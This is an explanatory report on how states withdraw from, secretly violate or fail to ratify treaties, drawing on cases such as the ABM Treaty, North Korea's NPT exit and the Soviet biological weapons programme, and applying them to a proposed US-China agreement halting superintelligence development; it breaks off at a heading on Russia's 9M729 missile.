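# Legal withdrawal, secret violation and non-ratification as signals of treaty reliability, and what each means for an AI halt

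## How states join, leave and break treaties, and what an AI halt would ask of them

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Its value to each state depends on what the others do, and a state can fail its treaty partners in three ways. It can leave lawfully through the treaty's exit clause, which lawyers call withdrawal or denunciation. It can remain a member and secretly violate the rules. Or it can sign the treaty but never take the further step of ratifying it, which would make it binding on that state.

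Legal withdrawal, secret violation and non-ratification give treaty partners very different amounts of warning. This matters for proposals that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Inspectors cannot stop an unreliable partner from openly leaving such a halt, and a long notice period does nothing about one that runs a hidden data centre.

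### From signature to being bound

The general rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about how treaties work. It entered into force on 27 January 1980, and United Nations records list 119 parties. Many of its rules on joining and leaving are defaults, which apply unless the states drafting a treaty agree on something else.

Representatives of states negotiate a treaty's text and then sign it. Signature can bind a state at once if the treaty provides for that. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not bind a state to the full text. Ratification is the later, formal act by which a state consents to be bound, and governments often need approval at home first (in the United States, from two thirds of the Senate). The treaty must then enter into force, either on the date or condition its text sets or, if it sets none, once every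 negotiating state has consented. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a "party" as a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force, so a state that has ratified is not a party until the treaty enters into force, which may require other states to ratify.

Years can pass between signing a treaty and being bound by it. Under article 18, a signatory must not do anything in that gap that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. This duty is much weaker than a duty to comply with the treaty. If a treaty capped the size of AI training runs, a signatory that trained one model somewhat over the cap before ratifying would probably be within its rights, while one that used the gap to rush for superintelligence would not. To cover this gap, states may agree under article 25 to apply a treaty provisionally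 before it enters into force, though normally any of them can stop by announcing that it does not intend to join. Provisional application looks close to indispensable for a halt, because a year of unrestricted training might produce the superintelligence the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Leaving, suspending and breaking

A party must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to. Article 54 allows it to leave under the treaty's terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent.

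Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party to a treaty with no exit clause is presumed unable to leave unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In those cases it must give at least twelve months' notice. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) recounts that Humphrey Waldock, one of the lawyers who prepared the Convention, wanted to list the kinds of treaty a state could leave and the kinds it could not, and put disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. His colleagues could not agree on the list, so the final text refers to the treaty's nature instead. A halt to superintelligence resembles disarmament more than a trade deal, so a state trying to leave a halt treaty that had no exit clause would have a weak case.

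In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General and the UN Human Rights Committee both rejected the attempt, on different legal grounds, and in 2000 North Korea submitted its overdue report under the covenant. As a general principle, according to Helfer, a withdrawal that ignores the conditions for leaving has no legal effect. The state remains a party, and if it stops complying it is probably in breach.

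Under article 70, a state that validly withdraws must meet all its treaty obligations until the withdrawal takes effect, and is then released from them. It remains responsible for any breach it committed while it was a party. Under article 68, it may revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before the notice takes effect.

A state that suspends a treaty stops carrying it out for a time but remains a party. Suspension is lawful if the treaty allows it or all the parties consent, and while it lasts the parties must not do anything that would obstruct a restart. A state that declares a suspension on its own, with no ground in the treaty or the Convention, openly breaches the treaty.

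Article 60 of the Convention covers material breaches, meaning either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may then terminate or suspend the treaty. In a treaty with more parties, the others may suspend or terminate it by unanimous agreement, and a state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the treaty is such that one party's material breach radically changes the position of every other party, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself. This last provision seems well suited to an AI halt.

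A material breach does not automatically end a treaty or remove the violator from it. It gives the other parties a right to suspend or terminate the treaty, which they can use only once they know about the breach. If they know and carry on as before, they can lose that right (article 45 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). A state using the right must notify the other parties and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. A government facing a rival's secret superintelligence project would presumably claim special urgency immediately.

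A state may also argue that circumstances have changed. Article 62 permits this only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state whose own breach caused the change cannot use the argument. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that the argument could succeed if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the countries inside it. That seems doubtful, because an outsider catching up is the most obvious danger to any halt, and the negotiators would struggle to claim afterwards that they had not foreseen it.

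### Three kinds of failure

| | Lawful? | Public or hidden? | Before or after the state is bound? | Warning to partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Yes, if the state follows the exit clause | Public | After | The notice period, most often six or twelve months |
| Covert violation | No | Hidden | After | None from the state; partners have to find out |
| Non-ratification | Yes | Public, though often without any announced decision | Before | Visible from the day of signature, but with no date by which partners have an answer |

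The table does not cover open breach. Partners learn of it about as soon as they would of a withdrawal, but they get no notice period.

Reliability here means the chance that a state will do what a treaty requires for as long as its partners are counting on it, and the time those partners have to adjust if it will not. A single score per country cannot capture both. Suppose two states have each failed in one treaty out of ten, one by leaving with a year's notice and the other by cheating, which its partners discovered years later. Both score 90 per cent, but the first state's partners need a plan for the year after an announcement, while the second's need inspectors and satellites. A country that signs freely but seldom ratifies may score higher than either, with a perfect record in the treaties it has joined, because it never joined the ones it would have found hard to keep.

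Withdrawals are also easier to count than secret violations, because they leave a written record. In earlier research, Helfer used the files of international organisations to identify 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Nobody can compile an equivalent list of secret violations, because the successful ones go undetected. A combined score would add an almost complete count to one that is incomplete by an unknown amount, and it would make the states that hide violations best look more reliable than they are.

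### A worked-out proposal for a halt

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose staff expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by its technical governance team in November 2025 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out fifteen articles with commentary. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus, and each member would hold a veto over the technical staff. Other countries would join as parties. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would probably last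 a couple of years before someone else caught up.

The draft limits the computing power used in training, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. It measures computing power in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. It bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Further training of existing models has a stricter ceiling of 10^23. These limits are low by 2025 standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so a new training run of that size would be illegal.

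The draft would also require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, a common AI chip of the time, to sit in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. At their rated speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. A cluster of that size could legally go undeclared, but it would need about a week to reach the monitoring line of 10^22 operations and about two years without a break to reach the ban at 10^24.

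However, limits on computing become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run at the legal maximum would after two years produce a model that once took nine times as much computing. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods, which is probably its most intrusive demand and the hardest to define.

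Governments would therefore have to locate and register their large clusters within 120 days, police their own researchers, admit foreign inspectors, and give twelve months' notice if they wanted to leave. They would also have to accept where a halt leaves them in AI relative to other countries. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks. The legal scholar Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that puts it permanently in second place.

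### Breakout, detection and response

Whether a halt survives one member's defection depends largely on three lengths of time. Breakout time (B) is how long a state needs to reach the forbidden capability once it starts trying. Detection delay (D) is the time from the start of a secret violation until the state's partners are convinced of it, which may be well after they first suspect it. Response time (R) is how long the partners then need to stop the state or match it.

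If a state runs a hidden project, its treaty partners can act in time only if the detection delay (D) plus their response time (R) is shorter than the breakout time (B). Their margin is B − D − R. With a breakout time of twelve months, a detection delay of five and a response time of four, they have three months to spare. If detection takes nine months instead, they are a month late. If a state withdraws lawfully, there is no detection delay, and the notice period adds to the partners' margin as long as the departing state keeps to the rules until the notice runs out.

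All three are hard to estimate, especially B. A state can cross a legal limit without being close to breaking out. With 1,600 hidden H100s, about $50 million worth at 2025 prices, it could complete a banned run of 10^24 operations in a week and still be a long way from superintelligence, though nobody knows how far. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips might make breakout time too short, and estimate that if the world dismantled its chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. For a state that has the chips but no building to put them in, a rough guide is Finke's figure of about four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Response time depends on the kind of response. Sanctions or sabotage might take weeks, but a partner that wants to catch up has to close whatever gap exists, and Finke puts the American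 lead over China at around seven months.

Politically, a halt was still remote in late 2026. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" at its launch, by the count in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei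 (2026), went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined legislation that included speed limits, but called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

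## Lawful withdrawal: notice, stated reasons and what leaving reveals

Lawful withdrawal is the easiest kind of treaty failure to follow from outside, because most of it is documented. A government decides to leave, notifies its partners in writing, waits out a notice period and is then no longer bound by the treaty. Its partners can see every step except the decision itself, which the government may make long before it notifies them.

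### From the decision to the end of obligations

International law lets each country settle who may decide to leave a treaty. In the United States, the conventional view is that the president can do so without Congress as long as the withdrawal follows the treaty's terms, though lawyers still dispute this (Helfer 2005, *Exiting Treaties*). Congress can put the country in breach of a treaty, for example by refusing to fund what the treaty requires, but it has no settled role in leaving one. On the conventional view, the president alone can therefore withdraw from a treaty that needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate.

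American courts have not decided whether a president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by members of Congress against Jimmy Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, and in 2002 a federal judge dismissed a similar suit over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In December 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

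Other countries make leaving harder. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) notes that Kosovo's constitution requires the same procedure for withdrawal as for ratification. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that ministers needed Parliament's authority before giving notice to leave the European Union. In the same year a South African court found that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government took back its notice. These rules also give treaty partners more warning, because a parliament has to debate a withdrawal in public, which adds weeks or months before the notice period starts. A president who can act alone can announce an exit and give notice on the same day.

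The notice must be in writing. Unless the head of state, head of government or foreign minister has signed it, the other parties may ask for proof of the sender's authority. Most notices are letters of two or three paragraphs, and most treaties do not require the departing state to give a reason.

Arms control treaties usually require a withdrawing state to give its reasons. Under the typical supreme-interests clause, a party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must tell its partners what those events are. Because the departing state makes that decision itself, weak reasons do not make its exit unlawful. The statement is still useful to its partners, because it publicly commits the government to an account of its motives that they can check against what they know.

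The departing state stays bound during the notice period and can change its mind, so the period allows time for bargaining as well as preparation. Even after leaving, the state must obey any rule that binds it as customary law, meaning law that arises from the general practice of states. A few treaties also keep some obligations in force after withdrawal. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves (Huikuri 2023).

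If the treaty has only two parties, one party's exit ends it. If it has more, the others normally remain bound to each other, and each can respond by leaving too. They may shut the departed state out of the benefits of membership where they can, but they may not treat its exit as a breach and suspend their own compliance. They may also take unfriendly steps that no treaty forbids, such as cutting aid or recalling an ambassador.

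Pressure of that kind is hard to organise because each government would rather another bore the burden. US law allows trade sanctions against states that ignore international limits on whaling, including states that have left the whaling convention or never joined it. According to Helfer, the United States had not imposed these sanctions on any whaling state by 2005, largely because it had more important business with countries like Japan and Russia. In the gravest cases, the UN Security Council can act against a threat to peace whether or not the state responsible belongs to a particular treaty.

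### Why leave when you could cheat?

Many scholars had treated withdrawal and violation as one thing, "defection". Helfer's 2005 article separates them on six grounds.

1. Exit is a formal and public act, while a state that violates a treaty often hides it.
2. Because exit is public, a state can use it, or the threat of it, to change the treaty or to satisfy a group at home. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO in the 1980s, took its funding with it, and later rejoined both.
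3. Exit is lawful. The treaty's own sanctions do not apply to a state that has left properly, and its partners gain no right to stop complying in return.
4. Different people at home are responsible. A breach may come from a legislature, a court, a private company or plain neglect, whereas someone with authority over foreign affairs has to choose an exit deliberately.
5. The effect on reputation differs. A state that announces its departure and follows the procedure shows some respect for the rules, so the damage is usually modest. However, abandoning a prominent treaty or organisation altogether can do more lasting harm than breaking one rule.
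6. The possibility of exit shapes the treaty in advance. It works as insurance, so more states join and they accept heavier obligations. A strict exit clause, on the other hand, discourages states that were never serious about complying.

These differences only partly explain why a government would leave openly if it could break the treaty in secret and probably not be caught. A large advantage of cheating is that the partners go on complying, whereas a state that leaves a two-party arms treaty frees its rival from the limits as well.

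Helfer argues that states may withdraw from a treaty rather than secretly violate it because withdrawal avoids the penalties for breach, gives them bargaining power that a hidden violation cannot, and does less damage to their reputation. A simpler reason is that cheating is often impossible or pointless. Some forbidden activities are too large to hide or involve too many people who might talk. Others, like a system meant to deter an attack, lose much of their value if nobody knows about them. Withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence of good character than it may seem, since some of the states that leave openly would have cheated if they could.

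### How much notice treaties require

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) reports that 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 treaties from the United Nations' published series had exit clauses. Human rights agreements nearly always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. The most common notice periods were twelve months and six months. An earlier survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 had found exit clauses in nearly 90 per cent, so the share depends heavily on the sample. Helfer notes that most of the treaties in Koremenos and Nau's sample were bilateral, which may have affected their result.

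Using the same dataset, Finke calculates that a four-month notice period would sit at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements, meaning roughly seven in ten required longer notice.

Most of the main arms control treaties have notice periods at the short end of the range, according to their texts. The table adds a few other agreements for comparison.

| Treaty | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
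| International Monetary Fund | None; exit takes effect when the Fund receives the notice | None |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | Tell all parties and the UN Security Council, with the extraordinary events |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | As above |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Tell the other party, with the extraordinary events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | As above |
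| START (1991) | 6 months | As above |
| Landmine ban (1997) | 6 months | Full explanation of reasons; exit cannot take effect while the state is in an armed conflict |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | Extraordinary events; same rule on armed conflict |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | 12 months | No notice in the first three years |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | One state's notice ends the treaty for everyone, and not before the end of 1936 |

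Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires a departing state to notify its partners "three months in advance", not six months as Finke mistakenly says.

According to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Koremenos and Nau also found that treaties dealing with an "enforcement problem" were more likely to have long notice periods. In such treaties each state would gain by breaking the rules while the others kept them, so an abrupt departure is especially harmful. Treaties dealing with a "commitment problem", where a government wants to limit its own future choices, were more likely to forbid exit for the first few years.

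The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal and the Paris Agreement requires a year, even though arms control is a textbook enforcement problem and partners in security treaties would need warning most. Governments probably accept short notice in these treaties because they fear being trapped in one while an enemy arms.

Partners can also get much more warning than a treaty's formal notice period requires. Donald Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but because the agreement bans early exits, the withdrawal took effect only on 4 November 2020, more than three years later. The United States rejoined after 107 days.

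### The United States leaves the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. The reasoning was that if one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles, and in a crisis both would be more tempted to fire first. Russia took over the Soviet Union's role in the treaty in the 1990s.

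George W. Bush came to office in 2001 openly wanting a missile defence. In October the Pentagon postponed some missile-tracking tests because they might have violated the ABM Treaty. On 13 December Bush announced that the United States would leave, and his government gave formal notice, which started the six-month notice period required by Article XV. Bush said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people", and gave terrorists, hostile smaller states and the end of the Cold War as reasons for leaving.

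It was debatable whether these were the "extraordinary events" the clause described. The Soviet Union had collapsed ten years earlier, and the missile threat from smaller states was largely a forecast. This did not affect the legality of the exit, because the treaty left the judgement to Washington.

The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002. Two days later the United States broke ground on a site for interceptor missiles in Alaska, and it installed the first one in 2004. Vladimir Putin called the decision to withdraw a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. On 14 June Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a nuclear warhead treaty that had been signed but never entered into force. Even so, the two countries had signed a new nuclear arms treaty in May, during the notice period.

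Here the exit clause worked as its drafters presumably intended. Russia had six months of formal warning, after months in which Bush had argued publicly against the treaty, and the defence it faced would take years more to build. The strongest evidence of American good faith is that the government postponed tests to comply with a treaty it was about to abandon. But Russia had no legal means of keeping the treaty in force, and the six months gave it no bargaining power if Bush had already made up his mind.

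### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

When North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, it promised not to make nuclear weapons. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance, found that North Korea's plutonium samples did not match its declaration. In early 1993 they asked to inspect two sites where they suspected it of hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal.

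On 11 June 1993, with one day of the three months' notice left, North Korea announced after talks with the United States that it was suspending its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. That deal collapsed after the United States accused it in October 2002 of running a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that only one day of the 1993 notice remained. It cited a hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution as its reasons. In October 2006 it tested a nuclear device.

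Whether this exit was valid depends partly on whether the 1993 notice was still in force. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal but has no rule for suspending one with a day left and resuming it a decade later. If North Korea revoked its notice in 1993, it had to give another three months' notice in 2003. The earliest it could then have left was 10 April 2003, provided that its January declaration counted as proper notice to all the parties and the Security Council.

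Another question is whether a state already in breach may use the exit clause. Article X does not explicitly forbid this. Opponents argue that a state should not be able to profit from its own violation by quitting when inspectors get close. The usual reply is that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving, so it gains less than it seems to, but its neighbours still face a nuclear weapon.

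The other NPT members have never settled whether North Korea is still a member. At a treaty meeting in 2003, the chair took custody of North Korea's nameplate so that nobody had to rule on the question. According to Finke, many parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States and others regard North Korea as a party in violation.

The Security Council did not need to decide either, because it could rely on its general power over threats to peace. In 2006, after North Korea's nuclear test, it used that power to demand that North Korea retract its withdrawal and to impose sanctions. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had said in 2003 that leaving the treaty "does not get them off the hook of the Security Council". The sanctions did not bring North Korea back into the treaty or stop its weapons programme.

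North Korea's formal notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 gave one day's warning, but the other parties had known for ten years that something was wrong. Its refusal of inspections in 1993 was a better signal than any formal notice. Counting this case as a withdrawal like the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 would be seriously misleading, because North Korea's alleged breaches came first and it left once inspectors had become a problem.

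### Preparing inside, then leaving

Helfer uses the term "temporal opportunism" for a withdrawal timed to exploit partners. States in a treaty often carry out their obligations at different times, so one can benefit from the others' compliance and then leave before doing its own part, possibly without breaking any rule.

The NPT lets members without nuclear weapons build civil nuclear industries and receive help with them, and the same plants that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. A member could therefore build up its plants lawfully under inspection, give three months' notice, and then use them to make bomb material. In 2005, Helfer saw Iran as the obvious worry. According to Finke, only North Korea had used the NPT's exit clause by mid-2026.

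Suppose a state would need 24 months after leaving to make a weapon, and its partners would need nine months to respond. If the state must give three months' notice, its partners have 18 months to spare. If it builds a large civil enrichment industry before leaving, and so cuts the 24 months to one, its partners respond five months too late. The notice period is the same in both cases, but in the second the state lawfully did more of the preparation while it was still a member.

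For this reason Helfer argues that opportunistic exit should damage a state's reputation about as much as a breach would. This seems right but is hard to apply, because a state that builds civil plants and later leaves after a neighbour attacks it looks, from outside, much like one that planned to leave all along. Partners would have to judge from details, such as whether the plants made commercial sense or whether the state resisted inspections it had earlier allowed.

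Treaty drafters have some ways to discourage withdrawal. Many investment treaties forbid exit for the first ten years and protect existing investments for ten years after a state leaves, because otherwise a government could attract foreign factories, quit and seize them. One proposal before the NPT's 2005 review conference would have required a departing state to justify itself at a special meeting of the members. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve a right to demand it back if the buyer leaves the NPT. That right is weaker than a ban on leaving, but it reduces what a departing state can expect to keep.

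### Suspending, and leaving before a war

Russia's conduct under New START is hard to classify as either withdrawal or cheating. The treaty, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation and alleged that the United States was not complying. Russia said it would still keep to the numerical limits, but it stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld data of its own. The treaty expired in February 2026, after the one extension its text allowed.

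New START allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension. If the alleged American violations had been real and serious, the general law of treaties could have given Russia a ground for suspending. Otherwise Russia's suspension was an open breach. The United States received no notice period and, although the limits supposedly remained, lost much of its ability to check them. A suspension like this is not evidence that a state is building more weapons, but it makes it harder for partners to find out, so any secret violation that follows would take longer to detect. A lawful withdrawal would at least have made clear which rules Russia considered itself bound by.

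The withdrawals from the landmine ban announced in 2025 were lawful, but they raise doubt about whether states will stay in a treaty when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced in March 2025, and Finland in April, that they intended to leave the 1997 convention, which forbids members to use, stockpile, produce or transfer anti-personnel mines. All five are NATO members that border Russia, which never joined the ban, and they gave the military threat from Russia as their reason for leaving. They gave formal notice between June and August, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026, around nine to eleven months after the announcements.

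The timing made sense under Article 20 of the convention, which prevents an exit from taking effect while the departing state is at war. The drafters wanted the ban to hold when armies would most like to use mines. A state that expects a war therefore has to leave before it begins. Ukraine, already fighting Russia, could not do so. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention instead, and several other parties objected that the treaty does not allow suspension.

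The five followed the procedure, explained themselves and left because of a danger that outsiders could see. But the treaty was meant to restrain countries that feel threatened, and these countries left when they felt threatened. A partner could reasonably conclude that they would be honest about leaving another treaty, but that they would keep their promises about weapons only as long as they felt safe.

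### What a withdrawal shows about a state

A withdrawal shows that a government no longer thinks membership is worthwhile and is willing to say so. If it keeps complying until the notice period ends, partners also learn that it has kept its promise to give warning at least once. They learn much less about whether it would cheat. The United States could not have hidden a national missile defence from Russia for long, so its conduct in 2002 is weak evidence of how it would treat a rule it could easily break in secret.

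Helfer conjectures that occasional withdrawals should do little harm to the reputation of a state that joins many treaties and stays in most of them, but that repeated withdrawals should harm it about as much as a record of violations. His argument is theoretical, and applying it requires care about which withdrawals to count. In his data, only 191 of 5,416 multilateral treaties had lost any member through withdrawal by the end of 2004, but those treaties account for more than 1,500 withdrawals, or about eight each. Some of these withdrawals were cooperative, because certain labour and shipping conventions require a state that joins the updated version to leave the old one.

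The reason for leaving matters as well. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of secretly breaking it, so the withdrawal was at least as much evidence about Russia's reliability as about America's. A withdrawal in March 2005 reflects worse on the United States. It left a protocol that gave the International Court of Justice authority over disputes about foreigners' access to their consulates, after the court had ruled against it over foreign prisoners on death row. The protocol had no exit clause, and the general rule required twelve months' notice if leaving was allowed at all, but the United States purported to leave at once. It did promise to obey the judgments already made against it.

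Helfer describes a 1984 experiment by John Orbell and colleagues in which people played a game where each could gain by exploiting the others, or could take a fixed payment and leave. Exploiters left in greater numbers than cooperative players, although the researchers had expected the opposite because the cooperative players were the ones being exploited. The result is weak evidence against assuming that a player who walks out was probably the honest one. Anonymous players with small sums at stake are a poor model of governments, so the experiment is a thin basis for judging any particular country.

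A withdrawal may show more about the government in office than about the country. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 after Joe Biden took office, and gave notice again in 2025 when Trump returned. American officials largely followed the treaty's procedures, but other parties could not have predicted these reversals from that record, and election forecasts would have been a better guide.

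## Covert violation: how cheating is hidden, discovered and proved

When a state cheats on a treaty in secret, its partners need time to notice something odd and more time to work out what it is. Even then, they often wait years before they say anything in public or act on it.

### What a cheater keeps

The main advantage of cheating secretly instead of withdrawing is that the other parties continue to restrain themselves, which can be worth a great deal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), Sergei Ivanov, a senior Russian minister, told the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, in 2007 that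 Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could deploy such missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China.

Russia could have left the INF Treaty on six months' notice. Instead it stayed, and in 2008 it began testing a missile that the United States later judged illegal. The United States remained bound until August 2019, about eleven years later. Coats said Russia's objective was to keep the United States bound while Russia violated the treaty, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 press statement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

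A cheater that stays in the treaty also keeps receiving data and complaints. According to Coats, when American officials confronted Russia about the missile, Russian officials demanded more information to find out how the United States had detected it. A complaint can therefore help a cheater hide its violation better.

A state that secretly violates a treaty can also remain an active member of it. The Soviet Union was one of three governments that held the official records of the Biological Weapons Convention. In March 1980 it took part in the treaty's first review conference while running a vast germ weapons programme.

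### From decision to proof

Covert violations tend to pass through seven stages, though not always in this order.

1. A few officials decide to break the rule, sometimes before the treaty binds their state.
2. They conceal the work, usually inside something the treaty permits.
3. Something makes a partner suspicious, such as an accident, a satellite photograph or an odd laboratory result.
4. That partner becomes confident, in private, that it is seeing a violation.
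5. The partner makes a public accusation.
6. The accused state denies it, and often makes an accusation of its own.
7. Evidence or a confession settles the matter, or the dispute stays open for years.

The detection delay (D) ends when a partner becomes privately confident that another party is cheating. Governments share intelligence selectively, so each partner has its own D, and a country without large intelligence services may reach that conclusion years after an ally does.

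### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. According to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Britain's first draft provided for on-site inspection, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed this. The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty.

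| Date | Event | Time since the treaty took effect |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1971 | Soviet leaders approve the expansion | About 3 years before |
| March 1975 | The convention enters into force | 0 |
| April 1979 | Anthrax breaks out in Sverdlovsk | 4 years |
| March 1980 | The United States raises the outbreak in public; Moscow blames bad meat | 5 years |
| October 1989 | The director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defects to Britain | 14 years 7 months |
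| March or May 1990 | Britain and the United States protest to Moscow | About 15 years |
| 1992 | Boris Yeltsin admits the programme | About 17 years |

Soviet officials placed much of the work in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in all, including at least seven or eight plants that together could have begun making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of being ordered to. A plant that has not yet received such an order is probably much easier to pass off as a vaccine factory than one already filling bombs.

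The Sverdlovsk epidemic killed more than sixty people. American analysts quickly rejected the Soviet explanation of tainted meat, and on 24 March 1980 the Soviet news agency Tass called the accusations part of a plan to spur the arms race, according to the National Security Archive. Outsiders could not settle the question until they were able to study the victims, as Matthew Meselson and colleagues did in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). They found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from a military laboratory, livestock had died further along the same line, and the strip matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. They concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the laboratory.

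Even that would not have proved a violation, because the convention permits work on defences against germ weapons. Seventeen years passed between the treaty's entry into force and the Russian admission, and more than ten of them fell between the outbreak and the defection of Vladimir Pasechnik, the laboratory director. Western governments strongly suspected a violation throughout, but they had no source who had worked inside the programme. Much of what outsiders know still comes from such people. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) notes that all the Soviet documents from the time remained classified. The officers who ran the programme have spoken only to deny it.

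Britain and the United States protested within about seven months of Pasechnik's defection. Leitenberg's testimony dates the protest to mid-March 1990, while a presentation from the University of Maryland's security studies centre, CISSM (2013), dates it to 15 May. They kept it private, presumably because Mikhail Gorbachev was politically weak and they needed him for other things. Between May 1990 and July 1991 senior officials, including George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher, pressed the matter as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew of it. His own officials did not believe the denials. When Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior weapons scientist, brought the draft reply to the foreign ministry, deputy minister Victor Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true".

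Yeltsin confessed to the programme and promised to abolish it, but left the men who had run it in their jobs. In September 1992, after further defections, Russia agreed to open its military laboratories. Talks on how to do this collapsed in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials took back the admission and described the Soviet work as purely defensive. Russia's present position, according to the NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, is that it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work. Outsiders cannot check this from a distance, because any country with a large drug industry has equipment that could also be used to make biological weapons.

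### Russia's 9M729 missile

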